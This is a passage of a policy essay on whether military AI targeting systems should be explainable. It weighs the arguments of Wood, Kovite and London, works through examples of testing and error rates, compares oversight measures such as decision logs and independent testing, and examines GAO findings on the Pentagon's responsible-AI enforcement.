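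The legal argument for explainable AI is stronger when a target is hard to confirm by other means. A second photograph can confirm that a vehicle is a launcher, but a man whom software flagged because his phone records resemble those of militants may have no visible feature to photograph. The pattern in his records is then most of the evidence against him, and a commander who cannot see the pattern cannot judge whether it has an innocent explanation, such as his work as a journalist.

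Explanations can also expose errors, such as the radar classifiers' reliance on grass, before a system is deployed. Engineers have time to run several explanation methods and test what they find, unlike an analyst in the middle of an operation. This is the least disputed argument for explainable AI, and even critics of a general requirement accept it.

Investigators need evidence after a strike, but they may not need an explanation shown to an officer at the time. If the army kept the model and its inputs, engineers could spend a week altering the inputs and recording how the output changed. But Sullivan thinks that when software weighs military advantage against civilian harm, its assessment would be impossible to evaluate in real time and only slightly easier afterwards. Unlike the identification of a vehicle, such an assessment has no ground truth to compare with the model's answer.

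### Arguments against a requirement

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) accepts that explanations help engineers design and repair systems but argues that they are much less useful to operators. Many autonomous weapons already in service contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals from enemy radar, and a ship's close-in defence system identifies threats mainly from their speed and heading. Operators need to know when such weapons work and when they fail, but they can learn this without being engineers.

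Some opaque systems are also used where they are unlikely to attack the wrong target. Wood's example is a DARPA programme that trained AI pilots for dogfights between fighter jets. People may be unable to explain why one of these pilots turned left, but it is much less likely to mistake a civilian for an enemy than software that searches a city.

Wood thinks opaque AI should be judged by whether people can predict a system's behaviour when they know what it will encounter. Testing can show whether they can, without an explanation of the system's reasoning. Critics often complain that nobody can predict what opaque AI will do, but Wood replies that nobody can fully predict what a soldier will do in an unmapped tunnel either, because nobody knows what is in the tunnel.

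Wood argues that explanations could make operations more dangerous in several ways. A short explanation may omit the feature that caused a mistake, while a full one may take too long to read or require a computer science degree to understand. Officers who have seen many sensible explanations may start to treat them as justifications and miss a bad one. Commanders might also assume that anyone can operate an explainable system, and move staff between systems without retraining them. Wood fears that explainability could become a formality, which would reduce the pressure to build experienced teams.

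These objections fit the experiments described earlier, in which explanations often made wrong answers more persuasive. But they are stronger objections to showing every operator an explanation than to requiring one from developers. Wood's case also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, test systems extensively and set them to avoid false positives, even if that means missing more real targets. The last assumption does not hold for an army that flags people with lower scores whenever it runs out of targets.

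A different objection comes from comparing AI with human judgement. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), by a lawyer who advises the American Red Cross on the law of war, describes experiments in which people gave false accounts of their own choices. In one, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the word pair. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. When the experimenter secretly switched the photographs and showed them the woman they had rejected, they noticed only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

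Such mistakes can be fatal in war. In 2015, US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. According to Kovite, an airman had asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people must be hostile. This reply assumed that the aircraft was aimed at the right compound, which was the point in doubt.

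If armies let people make lethal decisions for reasons they cannot accurately report, it seems unfair to reject a better-performing machine for the same fault. Kovite does not go that far, since she supports explainable AI and hopes it will make machines easier to correct than people. She expects that a machine asked to reassess a target would really do so. But a fixed detector gives the same image the same score every time, so it would help in a case like Kunduz only if someone gave it new evidence or used a different check. Language models can also produce false accounts of their own reasoning, the same weakness she finds in people.

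Medicine offers another argument for relying on tested performance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades with good evidence that it worked but no knowledge of how. He argues that careful testing matters more than explanation when people understand the underlying causes poorly. A similar argument would support trusting a launcher detector that had passed thousands of realistic trials.

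Requiring explainable AI could also cause more deaths if it led an army to use a less accurate model. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers and 900 other vehicles. A neural network finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 9 other vehicles. An interpretable model finds 80 and wrongly flags 27. If commanders followed every recommendation, using the interpretable model would leave 10 more launchers able to fire and lead to 18 more strikes on the wrong vehicles.

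The interpretable model could still lead to fewer wrong strikes if its reasons helped reviewers catch mistakes. Reviewers would have to catch at least 19 of its 27 wrong flags if they caught none of the network's 9, and at least 22 if they caught 3 of the network's. An army cannot know which model is safer until it measures how many wrong flags reviewers catch with each, which it could do in an exercise. For tables of records, an interpretable model may be no less accurate, as Rudin found.

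Hegseth's argument about speed is harder to assess because he doesn't distinguish between kinds of delay. Rebuilding an image detector as an interpretable model might take years, but recording a model's version takes almost no time. An enemy's progress in AI could be a good reason not to rebuild the detector, but it is a poor reason to leave the version unrecorded.

### Can testing replace explanation when data are scarce?

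Testing can largely replace explanation if an army has enough independent examples from the conditions in which it will use the system. London's comparison depends on this condition. A drug trial can meet it by enrolling thousands of patients, but an army may have only a few dozen pictures of an enemy missile.

Suppose the army wants a detector that misses fewer than 1 percent of launchers in each of 12 combinations of terrain and season (four kinds of terrain, three seasons). Even if the detector misses none in testing, the army needs 299 launchers for each combination, or 3,588 in all, to support that claim. If it has only 240, it can test 20 in each. A detector that found all of them could still be missing up to 14 percent of launchers in any of the 12 combinations.

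An explanation can help testers use those few images well. Suppose the detector misses every launcher parked on tarmac, and only 2 percent of launchers are parked there. A random test of 20 launchers has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one on tarmac (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33), so the fault would probably go unnoticed. An enemy that discovered the fault could park all its launchers on tarmac. If an explanation suggested that the detector relied on the ground around a launcher, testers could look for a picture of a launcher on tarmac, and a single picture might expose the fault.

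An explanation cannot show that a detector is reliable. Even if it correctly shows that the detector responds to launch tubes, testers still don't know how often the detector mistakes water pipes for tubes. Explanation methods may also miss a fault that nobody thought to look for. Explanations are more useful for finding faults when data are scarce, but they are still not an adequate substitute for tests.

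If an army has neither a good test of a system nor a useful explanation of its output, it can still treat the output as a lead and confirm the target another way. That may be enough for a vehicle in open country. But when a person has been identified only by a pattern in phone records, there may be no independent source to confirm the identification, and the army then has little basis for relying on the system in an attack.

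### Alternatives to a general requirement

Armed forces have several narrower options, most of which they could combine.

| Measure | What it could reveal or prevent | Main cost | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable models for high-stakes steps | How each record affected a person's ranking | Expert design, and possibly some accuracy | Errors in the records themselves |
| Decision logs | Which model, data and people contributed | Secure storage and staff time | Why an opaque model gave its output |
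| Evidence links | The source and age of each claim | Time to open and read the sources | Evidence that the software left out |
| Limits on use outside tested conditions | Prevents use where nobody knows the error rate | Loss of the tool when conditions change | Errors within tested conditions |
| Independent testing | Error rates, and weaknesses that developers overlooked | Scarce examples and qualified testers | Rare errors and new enemy tactics |
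| Handlers trained on one system | Habits and recurring failures | Long training, repeated after updates | Errors about which handlers get no feedback |

An army can make the most consequential step interpretable without replacing every model. A neural network could find vehicles in images while a short scoring rule ranked the people or buildings connected to them. In the earlier farm example, such a rule might have shown that an informant's report contributed 30 of the farm's 88 points. If a reviewer then saw that the report was six years old, they could remove it and recalculate the score. The neural network would still be opaque, but the reviewer could see how its output contributed to the score.

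Decision logs would take up little space. If each proposed target needed 10 megabytes for images, records, scores and approvals, and staff considered ten proposals for each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days in Iran, the whole campaign would need 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Full video and copies of large language models would take much more. Keeping access to the model may be harder than storing the logs, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can retire it, leaving the army with only its answers.

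Some US records rules may already apply. The National Archives has advised agencies to keep records of AI use and results if they rely on them in decision-making, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The two congressmen in that report asked the White House about its retention policies and cited a near miss in which the US military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. A log could show whether software had identified the ship or had repeated a person's identification.

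Auditability also came up at a congressional hearing in September 2026, in testimony by Joseph Chapa, a philosopher and former chief AI ethics officer of the US Air Force. The hearing's official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, listed accountability and civilian protection among the urgent questions. An auditable record is useful only if an auditor outside the chain of command may read it. If the unit that carried out a strike also decides which records to release, even a complete log will do little for accountability.

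Evidence links would connect each claim in a summary to the photograph or report it came from, but reading the sources takes time. If each of 2,000 targets had five links and each link took a minute to check, reviewers would need about 167 hours. The commander may also lack clearance for some sources. A language model can also attach a real report to a claim that the report doesn't support, so a link helps only if somebody reads the source.

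Limits on use would require an army to define the conditions it had tested. For an image detector, these might include the sensor, viewing angle, terrain, season and types of vehicle. Software could check some of them and withhold the detector's score if, for example, the image came from an untested camera. Such a rule would have stopped the Air Force program described earlier from reporting 90 percent confidence on images from a new sensor.

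These limits do the most harm at the start of a war, when conditions are new and commanders most want help. In Ukraine in 2022, a strict limit would have kept Maven out of use until developers had retrained and tested it for snow and tanks. An army could instead let a senior officer override the limit for a fixed period, record the reason and require a second source for every target. The officer would then be accountable for a specific decision to accept an unknown error rate.

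Images set aside for independent testing can't be used for training. If an army has 400 independent pictures of launchers and reserves 299 to test for a 1 percent miss rate, developers can train on only 101. Synthetic images can make up part of the shortfall. Testers outside the company and the programme office have less reason to choose easy examples, but they may repeat the developers' labelling mistakes if they use the same intelligence.

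Wood prefers handlers who train with one system and stay with it. His example is his dog, Buddy, who sniffs in at least six ways that Wood can tell apart. When Buddy sniffs because he knows food is nearby, Wood has to put him on a lead in case the food is poisonous. A stranger could learn that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but would not know Buddy's usual sniffing well enough to compare. Similarly, a handler might notice that a detector produces an unusual cluster of scores whenever fog comes in, long before engineers understand why.

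This seems most practical for a small number of systems that change slowly, unlike Maven. Each headquarters could have a few dedicated Maven handlers, but they would need time to learn each new version before anyone relied on their judgement. They would also need to find out what strikes had hit, or they could become confident without becoming accurate.

A handler's knowledge is also hard to audit. An experienced handler who rejects a target because the output "looks wrong" may be right, but Kovite's experiments suggest that the handler's stated reasons could be false. An army would have to record each handler's predictions and check how often they were correct, much as it would test the software.

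Requiring all military AI to be explainable would cover many harmless systems, and developers might still meet the requirement with an unhelpful heat map. Requirements should instead depend on what the system does. Every system that contributes to a target should keep a log and show the source and date of its evidence, because these measures cost little and don't depend on progress in AI. Developers should have to check whether a model has learned bad rules before they release it. Commanders should be able to rely on an opaque model for objects such as launchers if testers have measured its error rate in similar conditions or staff can confirm the target independently. When software nominates a person as a target based on a pattern in data and nobody can confirm it another way, reviewers should be able to see the reasons, and an interpretable model is the surest way to provide them.

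### Who would enforce the rules?

The best public evidence on whether an armed force can enforce rules like these comes from the United States. On 14 October 2026, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February, according to the report.

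A central office was responsible for putting the policy into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office could employ up to ten people for this work but had filled only three of the posts in February. That is one person for every 126 uses of AI, or one for every 38 with all ten posts filled. Most of these uses have nothing to do with targeting, and other parts of the department also test and oversee AI. Even so, three people could examine the training data and test results for at most a small share of the systems.

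Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council where different parts of the department were supposed to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told GAO they had difficulties during this period that more collaboration could have eased.

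GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ, and some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations. This may be a good sign, because a team that reports no risks may not have looked for any.

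Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, the share of all projects whose officials did not know about monitoring could be from 7 to 65 percent. The three answers are still worrying, because an army that doesn't monitor a system after deployment may not notice when new terrain or a new sensor makes it unreliable. Without monitoring, developers would also lose the examples they need to correct the system.

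The tenets have limited force. They come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that it is "not a department instruction". A project manager who ignores them may face no formal consequence. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and to give the council a charter that sets out its duties and how often it should meet, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define who is responsible for what in its AI work.

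Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as "operationally effective AI". He is largely right about testing and monitoring, because commanders have as much reason as civilians to want to know when a detector fails. But responsible and effective can diverge when a campaign rewards the number of targets struck. An inaccurate system might then look effective to its users, especially if nobody checked what the strikes hit.

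Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has senior officers responsible for AI, and an ethics panel set up in 2021 offers advice and scrutiny, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). A panel can identify a weak test, but only someone with the authority to refuse approval can keep a system out of use.

In November 2026 it became harder for outsiders to find out who had such authority in the United States. The Pentagon had renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's redesigned website listed only two leaders. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme.
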